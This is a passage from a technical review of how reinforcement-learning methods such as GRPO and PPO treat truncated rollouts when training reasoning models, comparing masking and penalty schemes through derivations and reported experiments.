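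$$\Phi = \sum_i A_i(|y_i| - 1) - \sum_i A_i = \sum_i A_i|y_i| - 2\sum_i A_i$$

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, which removes the last term. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the share of correct rollouts is $\mu$, each correct rollout has an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and each wrong one has $-\mu/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting these gives

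$$\Phi = G\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}})$$

where $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the mean lengths of the correct and incorrect rollouts. GRPO therefore favours longer responses when correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones, and shorter responses when they are shorter.

Truncated rollouts have a large effect on this comparison because they are the longest in the group and nearly always count as incorrect. Take three correct rollouts of 4,000 tokens, two wrong ones of 3,500 and three truncated at 8,000:

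| Treatment | Mean length if correct | Mean length if incorrect | Length mass | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated scored as wrong | 4,000 | 6,200 | about −8,500 | shorter responses |
| Mask-before | 4,000 | 3,500 | about +1,200 | longer responses |

The same eight rollouts push response length in opposite directions depending on how masking is applied. With mask-before, the model learns only that its correct answers were somewhat longer than its wrong ones. This pushes it toward longer responses, and no penalty offsets this push when a response gets too long to finish.

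The derivation assumes that every rollout has an end token, but truncated rollouts have none. Counting only the tokens that are present changes the first total by about 5, which is too little to change the sign.

A more serious restriction is that the advantages must sum to zero, so the result doesn't cover mask-after, the type MicroCoder-GRPO uses. Mask-after's advantages give a length mass of about +10,000, but this figure is meaningless. Giving every rollout an advantage of +1 would also produce a large positive length mass, even though a constant advantage leaves the model unchanged on average.

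A cruder model can handle mask-after by assuming that a response has the same small chance $h$ of ending at every token. A finished rollout then pushes $h$ up very nearly in proportion to $A_i(1/h - |y_i|)$, and a truncated one in proportion to $-A_i|y_i|$. In the group above, five responses ended in 43,000 tokens, so $1/h$ is about 8,600. The total push towards ending sooner is about 28,500 with no mask, 9,900 with mask-after and −1,200 with mask-before. Mask-after still favours shorter responses here, but only about a third as strongly as no mask.

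With fewer truncated rollouts, mask-after can turn a push towards shorter responses into a push towards longer ones. Take four correct rollouts of 4,000 tokens, three wrong ones of 3,000 and one truncated at 8,000. The push towards ending sooner is about 5,700 with no mask and −2,300 with mask-after, so only the penalty on the truncated rollout kept responses from growing. Something similar may have happened in MicroCoder-GRPO's runs, though the paper doesn't compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses. The calculation also assumes that responses end at random, whereas real models usually stop after giving an answer.

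Han and colleagues average the loss over tokens, as DAPO does. The original GRPO instead averages within each response. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this creates a separate bias towards longer responses when accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high, though the effect in GRPO is not very significant. The effect was more visible when Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's original averaging. Incorrect responses remained much longer than correct ones, which they attribute to too little pressure against long incorrect responses.

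Cliff keeps the penalty on truncated rollouts. Its second model might find no mistake in reasoning that was only cut off by the length limit, and nearly the whole response would then escape the penalty. Han and colleagues avoid this by treating every token of a truncated rollout as part of the mistake. They say this rule is necessary to keep responses from growing longer, but they support it with an algebraic argument and report no run without it.

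Cliff's results support DAPO's concern about penalising sound steps in wrong rollouts that finished. With the strongest second model, Cliff raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average mathematics score from GRPO's 61.7% to 65.7%, while responses grew from 1,279 to 1,506 tokens. When the sound opening of a wrong rollout was rewarded as much as a correct rollout, responses grew to 1,959 tokens and the score fell to 64.0%.

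### Leaving out long attempts in other training runs

Nohara and colleagues came close to testing mask-before when they tried and failed to replicate GFPO, a method meant to shorten responses. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and trained on only the eight shortest, so the longest rollouts counted in neither the baseline nor the loss, as with mask-before. On both models they tried, responses ended up longer than when they used DAPO with no length penalty.

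They suggest that the filter removed the long wrong answers that would have trained the model to be brief. This fits the length analysis, but the GFPO paper reported shorter responses, so the outcome evidently depends on the set-up.

The strongest result in favour of mask-after comes from a task with a limit on turns as well as tokens. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find small details in large images by zooming in on one region after another. Training stopped each attempt after six turns or 32,000 tokens, and at first more than 20% of attempts reached one of these limits.

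| Treatment | Hard images (%) | Medium (%) | Easy (%) | Turns per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished attempts scored as 0 | 32.2 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Unfinished attempts masked | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.4 | 5.5 |

The gain of 12 points on hard images is far larger than any benefit from masking in the mathematics experiments. The masked model also learned to continue well past its training limit. On hard images, about 14% of its correct answers took eight or more turns, compared with 1% for the unmasked model. DeepCoder's developers claimed this benefit for masking, and here the comparison includes an unmasked control.

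Several features of the setup favoured masking. The test allowed up to 32 turns, more than five times the training limit, so a habit of answering early hurt performance. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also trained on about 6,000 successful searches, which included examples of exploring and backtracking. A search that runs out of turns may often not have reached the right part of the image yet, whereas a mathematics response that runs out of tokens may be stuck in a loop.

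Even so, the mask didn't fully make up for the short limit. When Lai and colleagues raised the training limit from six turns to 12, accuracy on hard images improved more slowly but reached a higher level.

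## Masking with a learned critic in EasyPPO

Most of the masking experiments described so far used GRPO, where each rollout's baseline comes from other rollouts on the same prompt. PPO's baseline comes from a critic that is also trained on rollouts, so a developer who masks truncated rollouts must also decide whether to train the critic on them. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from Berkeley and Princeton, reported that this choice can determine whether training works. When they withheld truncated rollouts from both the policy and the critic, a coding model's truncation rate climbed towards 100%. Their method, EasyPPO, masks truncated rollouts in the policy update but still trains the critic on them.

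### What the critic learns from truncated rollouts

*Actor-only filtering* leaves truncated rollouts out of the policy update but still trains the critic on them ("actor" is another name for the policy). *Joint filtering* leaves them out of both. In verl, the library that Zhou and colleagues used, the policy loss and the critic's loss take separate masks, so both kinds of filtering are easy to set up.

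Training moves the critic's prediction towards the average reward of the rollouts it sees, because that average minimises the squared error. Suppose ten rollouts on one problem include three right answers, two wrong ones and five truncated rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A critic that sees all ten should predict 0.30, while one that sees only the five finished rollouts should predict 0.60. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the prediction, the three treatments compare as follows:

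| | No filtering | Actor-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each right rollout (3) | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Each wrong rollout (2) | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Each truncated rollout (5) | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the five finished | +1.50 | +1.50 | 0 |

Under joint filtering, the finished rollouts' advantages cancel, as they do under mask-before, so finishing earns nothing by itself.

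### Why joint filtering lets truncation spread

The cancellation in the table also occurs beyond these ten rollouts. Zhou and colleagues prove that joint filtering follows the gradient of completed-only reward. Their proof covers a single prompt, treats the whole response as one action, and assumes the critic's prediction is exact.

Let $C$ be the set of responses that finish, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$. The completion probability and the completed-only reward are

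$$p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y) R(y)$$

The quotient rule gives the gradient of $\bar r$:

$$\nabla \bar r = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) \;-\; \bar r\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

Since $\nabla p$ is the sum of $\nabla \pi(y)$ over the same finished responses, the two terms combine. Replacing $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$ then turns the sum into an average over finished responses:

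$$\nabla \bar r = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\big(R(y) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \,\big|\, C\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average policy update under joint filtering. It uses only finished responses and subtracts $\bar r$, which a critic trained only on those responses learns to predict.

Suppose a model finishes 50% of its attempts at a problem and gets 60% of those right. After more training, it finishes 30% and gets 70% of those right. Completed-only reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but overall reward, the product of the two rates, falls from 0.30 to 0.21. In 100 attempts, the model now gives 11 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones.

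### The push that actor-only filtering restores

With actor-only filtering, the policy update still averages over finished responses, but the critic now predicts the overall expected reward on the prompt, $J = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Adding and subtracting $\bar r$ splits the update in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - J)\nabla \log \pi \,\big|\, C\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar r)\nabla \log \pi \,\big|\, C\big] + (\bar r - J)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi \,\big|\, C\big]$$

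The first term is $\nabla \bar r$, as before. The expectation in the second is $\sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi(y) / p$, which equals $\nabla p / p$, or $\nabla \log p$. The update is therefore

$$\nabla \bar r + (\bar r - J)\,\nabla \log p$$

The second term makes the model more likely to finish whenever finished responses have a higher average reward than responses overall. In the ten-rollout example, the gap $\bar r - J$ is 0.30, which is also the average advantage of the five finished rollouts in the table.

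If truncated rollouts score zero, then $J = p\bar r$ and the gap is $(1-p)\bar r$. Dividing the unfiltered gradient by $p$ to put it on the same scale gives $\nabla \bar r + \bar r \nabla \log p$. Actor-only filtering therefore keeps a fraction $1-p$, the truncation rate, of the usual push towards finishing, as mask-after did in the single-weight calculation.

For a single prompt, this update also has an objective of its own. Substituting $(1-p)\bar r$ for the gap gives

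$$\nabla \bar r + (1-p)\,\bar r\,\nabla \log p = \bar r\,\nabla\big(\log \bar r + \log p - p\big)$$

so training climbs $p\,\bar r\,e^{-p}$, where unfiltered training climbs $p\,\bar r$. (This follows from the formulas above and isn't in the EasyPPO paper.) In the example where joint filtering favoured the worse model, the new objective falls from 0.182 to 0.156, so actor-only filtering pushes the right way.

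The objective can still be higher for a model with lower overall reward when nearly every response finishes. If the completion probability fell from 100% to 80% while reward on completed responses rose from 0.60 to 0.63, overall reward would drop from 0.60 to about 0.50, but the objective would rise from 0.221 to 0.226. Actor-only filtering should therefore prevent runaway truncation, but it may not keep truncation low.

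### When the critic is wrong

Replacing $J$ with any other prediction $b$ in the derivation gives $\nabla \bar r + (\bar r - b)\nabla \log p$. With a mask, an error in the critic's prediction for a prompt therefore changes how strongly the model learns to finish, whereas without a mask it makes the update noisier but doesn't change it on average. If the critic predicted 0.70 instead of 0.30 for the ten-rollout problem, the average finished rollout would have a negative advantage. Training would then discourage finishing, and the masked truncated rollouts could not offset this.

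PPO with masking therefore needs a more accurate critic than PPO without it. This may be part of why actor-only filtering was unstable in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, although they didn't test this explanation.

The proof also treats a whole response as one action, whereas full PPO uses a separate prediction at every token. Zhou and colleagues note that the result for joint filtering may not hold exactly for full PPO. Suppose a response contains a mistake, and finishing after it earns an average reward of only 0.1, compared with 0.6 across all finished responses to the problem. If the critic predicts 0.6 throughout the response, finishing after the mistake has an average advantage of −0.5. Running to the limit has an advantage of 0, so the model learns to run to the limit when an attempt is failing. A critic that was accurate at every token would predict 0.1 after the mistake, and finishing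 would also have an average advantage of 0.

Real critics may be closer to the first case. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which the critic's predictions barely change within a response even when the true chance of success changes sharply. Standard training encourages this by giving the critic the same final outcome as its target at every token. *TPPO* (2026) shows examples where the critic's prediction moves opposite to the true value as the reasoning proceeds.

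If flat predictions are common, the one-action proof describes joint filtering better than its assumptions suggest. Flat predictions would also weaken actor-only filtering, because a flat prediction of 0.30 would still give finishing after the wrong turn an average advantage of −0.20. An accurate critic trained on all rollouts would never give finishing a negative average advantage in this example.

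The remaining assumption is that PPO's clipping has no effect. Clipping probably made little difference here, because it limits how far the policy moves over several updates on the same batch, and Zhou and colleagues made only one. The proof also omits the small penalty their runs included for moving away from the starting model.

### A bound on the remaining bias

Actor-only filtering doesn't recover the unfiltered policy gradient, because truncated rollouts are still missing from the update. Zhou and colleagues bound the difference. Let $Z = (R - b)\nabla \log \pi(y)$ be one rollout's contribution for a fixed baseline $b$, and suppose its size never exceeds $\Gamma$. The average over all rollouts is

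$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = p\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{truncated}]$$

Subtracting this from $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C]$ leaves $1-p$ times the difference between two averages, neither of which is larger than $\Gamma$. Therefore

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[Z] \big\| \le 2\Gamma(1-p)$$

The inequality in the EasyPPO appendix is missing the subtraction on its left side, but the surrounding text makes clear that it is about the difference between the two gradients.

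The bound guarantees a small difference only when truncation is rare. At a truncation rate of 5%, the difference is at most a tenth of $\Gamma$. At 50% it can be as large as $\Gamma$, which is also the largest the full gradient could be. The bound holds for any fixed baseline, including the one that joint filtering uses, so it isn't a reason to prefer actor-only filtering. The two methods give nearly the same update when few rollouts are truncated. Their updates differ more as truncation grows, and only one of the methods counteracts that growth.

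### Coding and mathematics runs

Zhou and colleagues compared the three treatments on programming problems whose answers earn a graded score, whereas most of the experiments above used right-or-wrong rewards. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 347 responses from DeepSeek-V3.1 that had scored above zero. Reinforcement learning then used 200 generated problems, a 32,768-token limit and batches of 512 rollouts, 32 for each of 16 problems. They trained the critic alone for 30 steps before updating the policy.

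| Treatment | Truncation | Reward of finished rollouts | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint filtering | rose towards 100% | improved | stayed low |
| No filtering | not described in the text | not described in the text | collapsed repeatedly |
| Actor-only filtering | lower overall, with a spike near step 160 | higher overall | highest, with a drop near step 160 |

In the joint-filtering run, the responses that finished kept getting better while fewer and fewer finished, which closely matches the proof. As with Skywork's mask-before run, the proof explains why nothing stopped truncation from rising, but not what caused the rise.

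Both kinds of filtering failed in the team's mathematics runs, although the repeated collapses without a mask in the earlier runs seem to support *DAPO*'s argument that truncated rollouts add noise. The mathematics runs started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on DAPO's problems with an 8,192-token limit, and used 32 problems per batch with 16 rollouts each. Joint filtering again raised truncation, and both training reward and AIME 2024 accuracy declined. Actor-only filtering at first improved about as fast as no filtering, then collapsed.

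Zhou and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a set of question-answering tasks in which the model calls a search engine over several turns. These are the best validation scores from each run:

| Method | Truncated rollouts in the policy update | Coding | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | kept | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with actor-only filtering | masked | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
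| EasyPPO | masked | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The mask by itself lowered the AIME score by 3.3 points. Sampling noise could explain this drop, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 points. The masked run's collapse is harder to dismiss, although it was also seen in only one run. On coding and Search-R1, the masked run had the higher peak.

Peak scores also omit a later collapse. On Search-R1, PPO's scores eventually fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets, with or without the mask. The mask therefore did not make training stable, although a developer who saved the best checkpoint would still have a usable model.

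The different results on coding and mathematics could have several causes. The coding limit was four times as long, the coding rewards were graded, and the coding model had been fine-tuned on another model's solutions. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary these one at a time. Joint filtering did badly on both tasks where they tried it, but it is much less clear from their experiments whether PPO should mask truncated rollouts at all.

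### Repairing the critic

Actor-only filtering gives the critic a harder job than joint filtering does. Suppose a model solves a problem every time it finishes but finishes only half its attempts. The finished rollouts all have a reward of 1, so their variance is zero. Add the truncated rollouts and the variance becomes 0.25, the largest possible for rewards of 0 and 1. The critic's average squared error on a problem is

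$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - R)^2\big] = \big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

Training can remove the first part but not the second. As the critic's predictions improve, problems with highly variable rewards come to dominate its updates. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients at three points in a coding run.

EasyPPO divides each problem's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, so that problems with noisy rewards count for less. It also splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic. Gradient clipping shrinks an update that is too large, so an extreme rollout can reduce the contributions of all the other rollouts in its batch. With smaller batches, fewer rollouts are affected.

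The reweighting seems to matter more than the smaller batches. In coding runs with actor-only filtering and no reweighting, performance dropped and then recovered when the critic used one batch, but collapsed and did not recover when it used four. With reweighting, both the one-batch and four-batch versions kept their gains.

To test whether EasyPPO's stability was luck, the team trained three coding models with the full method and three with actor-only filtering, each from a different critic initialisation. Two of the three actor-only runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the methods were equally prone to collapse and two of the six runs failed, both would be actor-only runs one time in five. The full method also stayed stable on AIME and Search-R1, which strengthens the case.

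The paper lists no training configuration that combines the critic changes with an unmasked policy update. The repaired critic might have stabilised ordinary PPO as well, making the mask unnecessary. EasyPPO scored only 1.5 points higher than ordinary PPO on AIME, which is too small a difference to rule this out.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute PPO's instability to a different cause. They found that PPO on mathematics became stable for hundreds of steps when they made only one policy update per batch. Zhou and colleagues also made one update per batch, but their ordinary PPO runs collapsed on coding and search. Small, infrequent updates may be enough to stabilize PPO on mathematics with a limit of about 5,000 tokens, but not on coding and search.

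### Letting the critic score unfinished work

Masking and penalising treat all truncated rollouts alike, but a critic can estimate whether an unfinished response was going well. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues trained a critic alongside a 4-billion-parameter model, then froze the critic and used its prediction at the last token to set the reward. The reward was 1 if the prediction, corrected for response length, exceeded a threshold, and 0 otherwise, whether or not the rollout was truncated.

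Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, the critic ranked the correct one higher about 79% to 84% of the time, even among attempts that had used up their whole budget.

With a 4,096-token training limit, about half of the samples in each batch were unfinished throughout the 310-step run. The model still averaged 47.6% on mathematics tests that allowed 12,288 tokens, compared with 46.6% for PPO trained with real answer checks and the same 4,096-token limit. PPO with a 5,120-token limit reached 48.3%. These are single runs with small gaps, but removing the direct penalty for truncation did no obvious harm when the critic could still distinguish promising work from poor.

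The method has limits. When the team used the critic's numerical prediction as the reward instead of a yes-or-no judgement, the model in one run almost stopped finishing its responses. With a 1,024-token limit, only 0.7% of rollouts finished and the critic's judgement became unreliable. Training at that limit raised the share of training problems solved from 5.5% to 19.3%, but test accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

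*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, reverses EasyPPO's arrangement. Its policy learns from unfinished responses, while its critic learns only from finished ones. Here, "truncated" means paused. Generation stops after 8,000 tokens and resumes in the next training step, up to a total of 24,000. Once a paused response finishes, the critic learns from its outcome, whereas joint filtering with an 8,000-token limit would exclude every longer response from the critic's training.

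Until then, the method assumes that the critic's prediction would stay the same at the next token and calculates advantages from that. It scored 62% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B and took 60% less time than PPO with a 20,000-token limit to reach a similar score. If a developer is mainly concerned about the compute that long responses use, pausing them mostly avoids having to choose between masking and penalising them.

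### The corresponding masks in GRPO

In GRPO, a group's mean reward takes the critic's place. It estimates completed-only reward under mask-before and overall reward under mask-after.

| Where truncated rollouts count | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and policy update | no filtering | no mask |
| Baseline only | actor-only filtering | mask-after |
| Neither | joint filtering | mask-before |

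This correspondence is an inference from the formulas, since Zhou and colleagues tested filtering only in PPO. The main results agree with it. He and colleagues found that mask-before raised both truncation and completed-only accuracy while overall accuracy fell, as happened with joint filtering in coding. Because this pattern appeared in two experiments with different models, tasks and limits, it is more likely that the baseline was responsible in both.

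The results for the other pair agree less well. In Skywork's experiment, mask-after had more truncation than no mask, but in the EasyPPO coding runs, actor-only filtering had the lower truncation overall. The critic probably explains much of this difference. An inaccurate critic can push a model away from finishing for many steps, and one that learns from noisy rewards can make the run collapse. A group mean comes from the current rollouts each time, so it has random errors but can't drift in the same way. The collapses of actor-only PPO are therefore weak evidence about mask-after.

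The proof fits GRPO better than PPO in one respect. It treats each response as one action, which is a simplification for PPO but not for GRPO, because GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole response.

Other details make the correspondence inexact. GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects the size of a single problem's average update more than its direction, but it also changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. A group mean also needs several rollouts to be useful. Under mask-before, a group with only one finished rollout gives no signal, whereas a critic can still supply a baseline for that rollout. *What Broke & Why* describes a GRPO run in which masking discarded most of the batch and the reward stopped improving, and attributes the stall to too few surviving rollouts in each group.

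The verl code standardises PPO's advantages over the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The mask has to come after this step. In the ten-rollout example, actor-only filtering gives right answers +0.70 and wrong ones −0.30, with a mean of +0.30 over the finished rollouts. If a developer removed the truncated rollouts before standardising, subtracting the mean would leave +0.40 and −0.60, the same advantages as under joint filtering. Over a whole batch, this mistake would cancel the average push towards finishing, even with a critic that had learned from every rollout.

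## Open-R1's falling test scores and the objection to masking

Open-R1 was Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 models. In an April 2025 post, a month after DAPO's release, the team concluded that masking was essential for stable training. They also reported that test scores were falling while training rewards rose. The blogger kalomaze later used the case to argue that developers should never mask truncated rollouts.

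### What masking stabilised

A member of the team, lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept a public log of the experiments. The experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and used problems from Big-Math, a large collection of math questions with checkable answers. A typical run covered about 20,000 problems.

Plain GRPO was unstable, and response length rose sharply midway through training. The team suspected that truncated responses were the cause, as DAPO had, but first found two other remedies. Both changed GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. Replacing the reference with the current model every 100 steps helped, and dropping the penalty helped more.

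The team then tried masking in runs that updated the model four times on each batch instead of once. These runs had been unstable, and masking made them mostly stable. Three days later, lewtun called masking "essential to stability", apparently with repeated updates in mind. The log doesn't support this as a general claim, because training with one update per batch and no KL penalty had already been stable without a mask, at least over 20,000 problems.

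Making several updates on the same batch may make penalised rollouts more dangerous, because GRPO's clipping doesn't always limit how hard a token is pushed down. For a token with a negative advantage, clipping stops the downward push once the token's probability has fallen by 20% since the model generated it. If the probability has risen instead, the push has no cap, so a token that has become three times as likely gets three times the push. This can't happen with one update per batch, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. Truncated rollouts contain many tokens, nearly all with negative advantages, so masking these rollouts would remove much of the risk. The Open-R1 team didn't test this explanation. Hugging Face's TRL now has a setting, `delta`, that caps the push without a mask.

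In training with masking and four updates per batch, the truncation rate still grew to about 10% before declining, and the model wrote gibberish on some prompts. On a puzzle about dwarfs and teacups, it wrote four numbered steps in ordinary sentences, then a long string of hyphenated nonsense. The response earned no reward, but because of the mask, the update didn't directly discourage it.

### Rising rewards and falling test scores

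The failing run used the mask, no KL penalty and one pass through 20,000 random Big-Math problems. Its training reward went up, but lewtun's charts show that its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, improved at first and then declined.

The team suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier Big-Math problems improved test scores and reduced the decline. Training on DAPO's competition problems made rewards and test scores rise together.

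These results are evidence against masking as the main cause of the falling test scores. Responses were longer on the harder problems, so a mask would presumably have removed more of them, yet test scores improved. This inference assumes the later runs kept the mask, which was part of the team's planned baseline.

The rising reward also makes runaway truncation on the training problems seem unlikely. Hugging Face's current TRL code averages the logged reward over all rollouts, including masked ones, so a growing number of unfinished responses would lower it. Truncation could still have grown on the harder test problems alone. Open-R1's reward also included points for formatting, which could have hidden a small drop in accuracy.

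In a later comment that kalomaze quotes, the team declared the mystery solved. Raising the batch from 32 prompts to 128 had removed the collapse and left performance roughly stable. kalomaze read the accompanying plots differently:

| Prompts per batch | Plot labelled Big-Math | Plot labelled AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | not listed | collapsed |
| 64 | collapsed | no collapse yet |
| 128 | no collapse yet | perhaps starting to collapse |

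Larger batches could look more stable only because they mean fewer updates per pass through the data. One pass through 20,000 problems takes 625 steps with 32 prompts per batch, but about 156 with 128. If all the runs made a single pass, the largest-batch run may have ended before its decline began.

If increasing the batch size did fix the falling test scores, the cause was probably noisy updates. A larger batch makes each update less noisy but barely changes the average update, so it wouldn't remove a bias caused by the mask.

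kalomaze concedes that Open-R1 has too many confounding variables to prove that masking was at fault. The team's April log compares masked and unmasked runs on stability but not on test scores, and that is the comparison the argument needs.

A similar stall in 2026 had different suspected causes. The MiniCPM RL Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a 128,000-token limit. Its AIME 2025 score rose from about 61% to 74% in 150 steps, then didn't improve over the next 250. Meanwhile, its responses grew from around 30,000 tokens to between 45,000 and 50,000, and the truncation rate rose from about 1% to between 6% and 8%. The team blamed unsuitable training problems and GRPO's use of the same advantage for every token in a response. A version with a critic, trained on the same data as its GRPO baseline, reached 81%.

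### Testing the objection

kalomaze's wider argument doesn't depend on Open-R1. Users receive whatever a model produces, including responses that never finish, while a masked model trains only on the ones that do. This is a serious problem when users face the same length limit as the model did in training. If they allow more tokens, penalising truncation creates a mismatch too.

kalomaze also describes masking as the absence of pressure, so that a model has no reason to avoid whatever the mask hides. That is true of the truncated rollout itself, but under mask-after the finished rollouts in the same group can still make finishing more likely. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade project, the truncation rate fell by at least half during a masked stage. kalomaze accepts that masking can sometimes favour shorter responses by accident and objects that nothing guarantees it. MicroCoder-GRPO's results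 support this objection, since more masking led to longer responses.

The main reason kalomaze suspects the mask in Open-R1 is that harder problems need longer reasoning, so masking removes more rollouts on hard problems and should make the model worse at them. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Truncated rollouts are nearly always failures, so keeping them in the loss would make their long reasoning less likely. On this point, masking should do less harm than scoring truncated rollouts as wrong, which is one of the alternatives kalomaze recommends.

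The argument is stronger against mask-before. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct and the other seven hit the length limit. The correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 with no mask or with mask-after. With mask-before, it is the only rollout left in the group, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its only success on a hard problem.

The last part of the objection applies only to mask-after, which counts truncated rollouts in the baseline and then leaves them out of the loss. kalomaze considers this a second bias that can interact unpredictably with the first. It is a bias, but it is also what preserves the push towards finishing, and removing it gives mask-before. Suppose 60% of finished rollouts are right:

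| Truncation rate | Baseline under mask-after | Baseline under mask-before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The difference is small when truncation is rare, so the objection matters most in runs with a tight length limit. NVIDIA and "Tricks or Traps" also found the largest benefit from masking in such runs.

kalomaze would rather use a length penalty alone, fine-tune the starting model on its own shorter responses, or count truncated rollouts as failures. These are reasonable defaults, but a blanket rule against masking goes beyond the evidence. It would rule out the mask in Mini-o3, which added 12 points on hard images.

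### Library settings and recipes in 2026

The major open libraries mask overlong samples only if a developer turns the option on. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the same option as TRL, and Swift's *Command line parameters* describes the equivalent in ms-swift.

| Library | Masking option | Default | Treatment of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `mask_truncated_completions` | off | truncated rollouts count (mask-after) |
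| Unsloth | `mask_truncated_completions` | off | presumably as in TRL |
| ms-swift | `overlong_filter` | off | not specified in the manual |
| verl's DAPO recipe | none | length penalty available | truncated rollouts count |

TRL's documentation still cites DAPO for the view that masking is good practice for stability, although DAPO's best run did not use it. Instead of a mask, verl has an `overlong_buffer` setting that applies the soft overlong punishment, which covers the last 4,096 tokens in verl's example. RLinf's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* also describes DAPO's length technique as a penalty on long responses.

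TRL's mask has two side effects that are easy to miss. It removes the KL penalty from truncated rollouts along with the policy loss, so if a run uses that penalty, nothing keeps those responses close to the reference model. It also excludes their tokens from the logged entropy, so the entropy curve could look normal while the model fills its longest responses with gibberish. The logged truncation rate still includes masked rollouts, and lewtun found it very useful for spotting runs that were going wrong.

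The default length limits probably matter more than the default for masking. TRL stops responses at 256 tokens and ms-swift at 512. A developer who turned on masking for a reasoning model without raising the length limit would discard almost every rollout.

The 2026 papers discussed so far show no consensus:

| Recipe | Truncated rollouts |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, programming | masked |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, following instructions | scored as 0 |
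| MicroCoder-GRPO | some masked, repetitive ones penalised |
| EasyPPO | masked for the policy, kept for the critic |
| Cliff | penalised |

Several of these papers propose new ways to handle long or failed responses, so they probably aren't typical.

### Truncation on unfamiliar problems without a mask

Truncation can also become severe when training penalises it. In *Is It RL or Data?* (October 2026), Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and, for comparison, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers. Each problem listed a series of operations on a range of integers, and the answer was a single number.

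Chaudhry used TRL with masking off, so truncated rollouts stayed in the loss with a reward of 0. The token limit was 4,352 in both training and testing. The familiar test problems had two to five steps, like the training problems, while the unfamiliar ones had six to eight steps and wider integer ranges.

| Model | Familiar: accuracy (%) | Familiar: truncated (%) | Unfamiliar: accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar: truncated (%) |
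|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 4.3 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers, mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 2.0 | 27.3 | 12.2 |
| GRPO, easy problems | 74.3 | 3.0 | 33.8 | 26.2 |
| GRPO, mixed difficulty | 78.8 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 47.5 |
| GRPO, problems the starting model sometimes solved | 77.8 | 7.6 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| GRPO, rewarded only for finishing with an answer | 63.7 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |

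The trained models' scores are averages of three runs, except for the last row, which is a single run. Across the nine GRPO runs that rewarded correct answers, the truncation rate on unfamiliar problems ranged from about 20% to 55%.

The penalty may have failed to prevent this because it applied only to the training problems, and less often as the model improved. Longer working that fits within the limit on a five-step problem can easily exceed it on an eight-step one. In the mixed-difficulty runs, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. Those groups gave no training signal, including about length.

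In the last row, the reward depended on finishing with an explicit answer, whether right or wrong. Truncation fell on both sets of problems, but accuracy on the familiar set fell too. Chaudhry also accidentally raised truncation on validation problems to 36% with an early version of the fine-tuning recipe that didn't train the end-of-sequence token.

Truncation was most common on hard problems, as kalomaze expects. The models trained with GRPO on mixed difficulty hit the length limit on 13% of the hardest third of familiar problems. Their accuracy on that third still rose from 29% before training to 58%, so penalising truncated rollouts didn't stop them from improving on hard problems.

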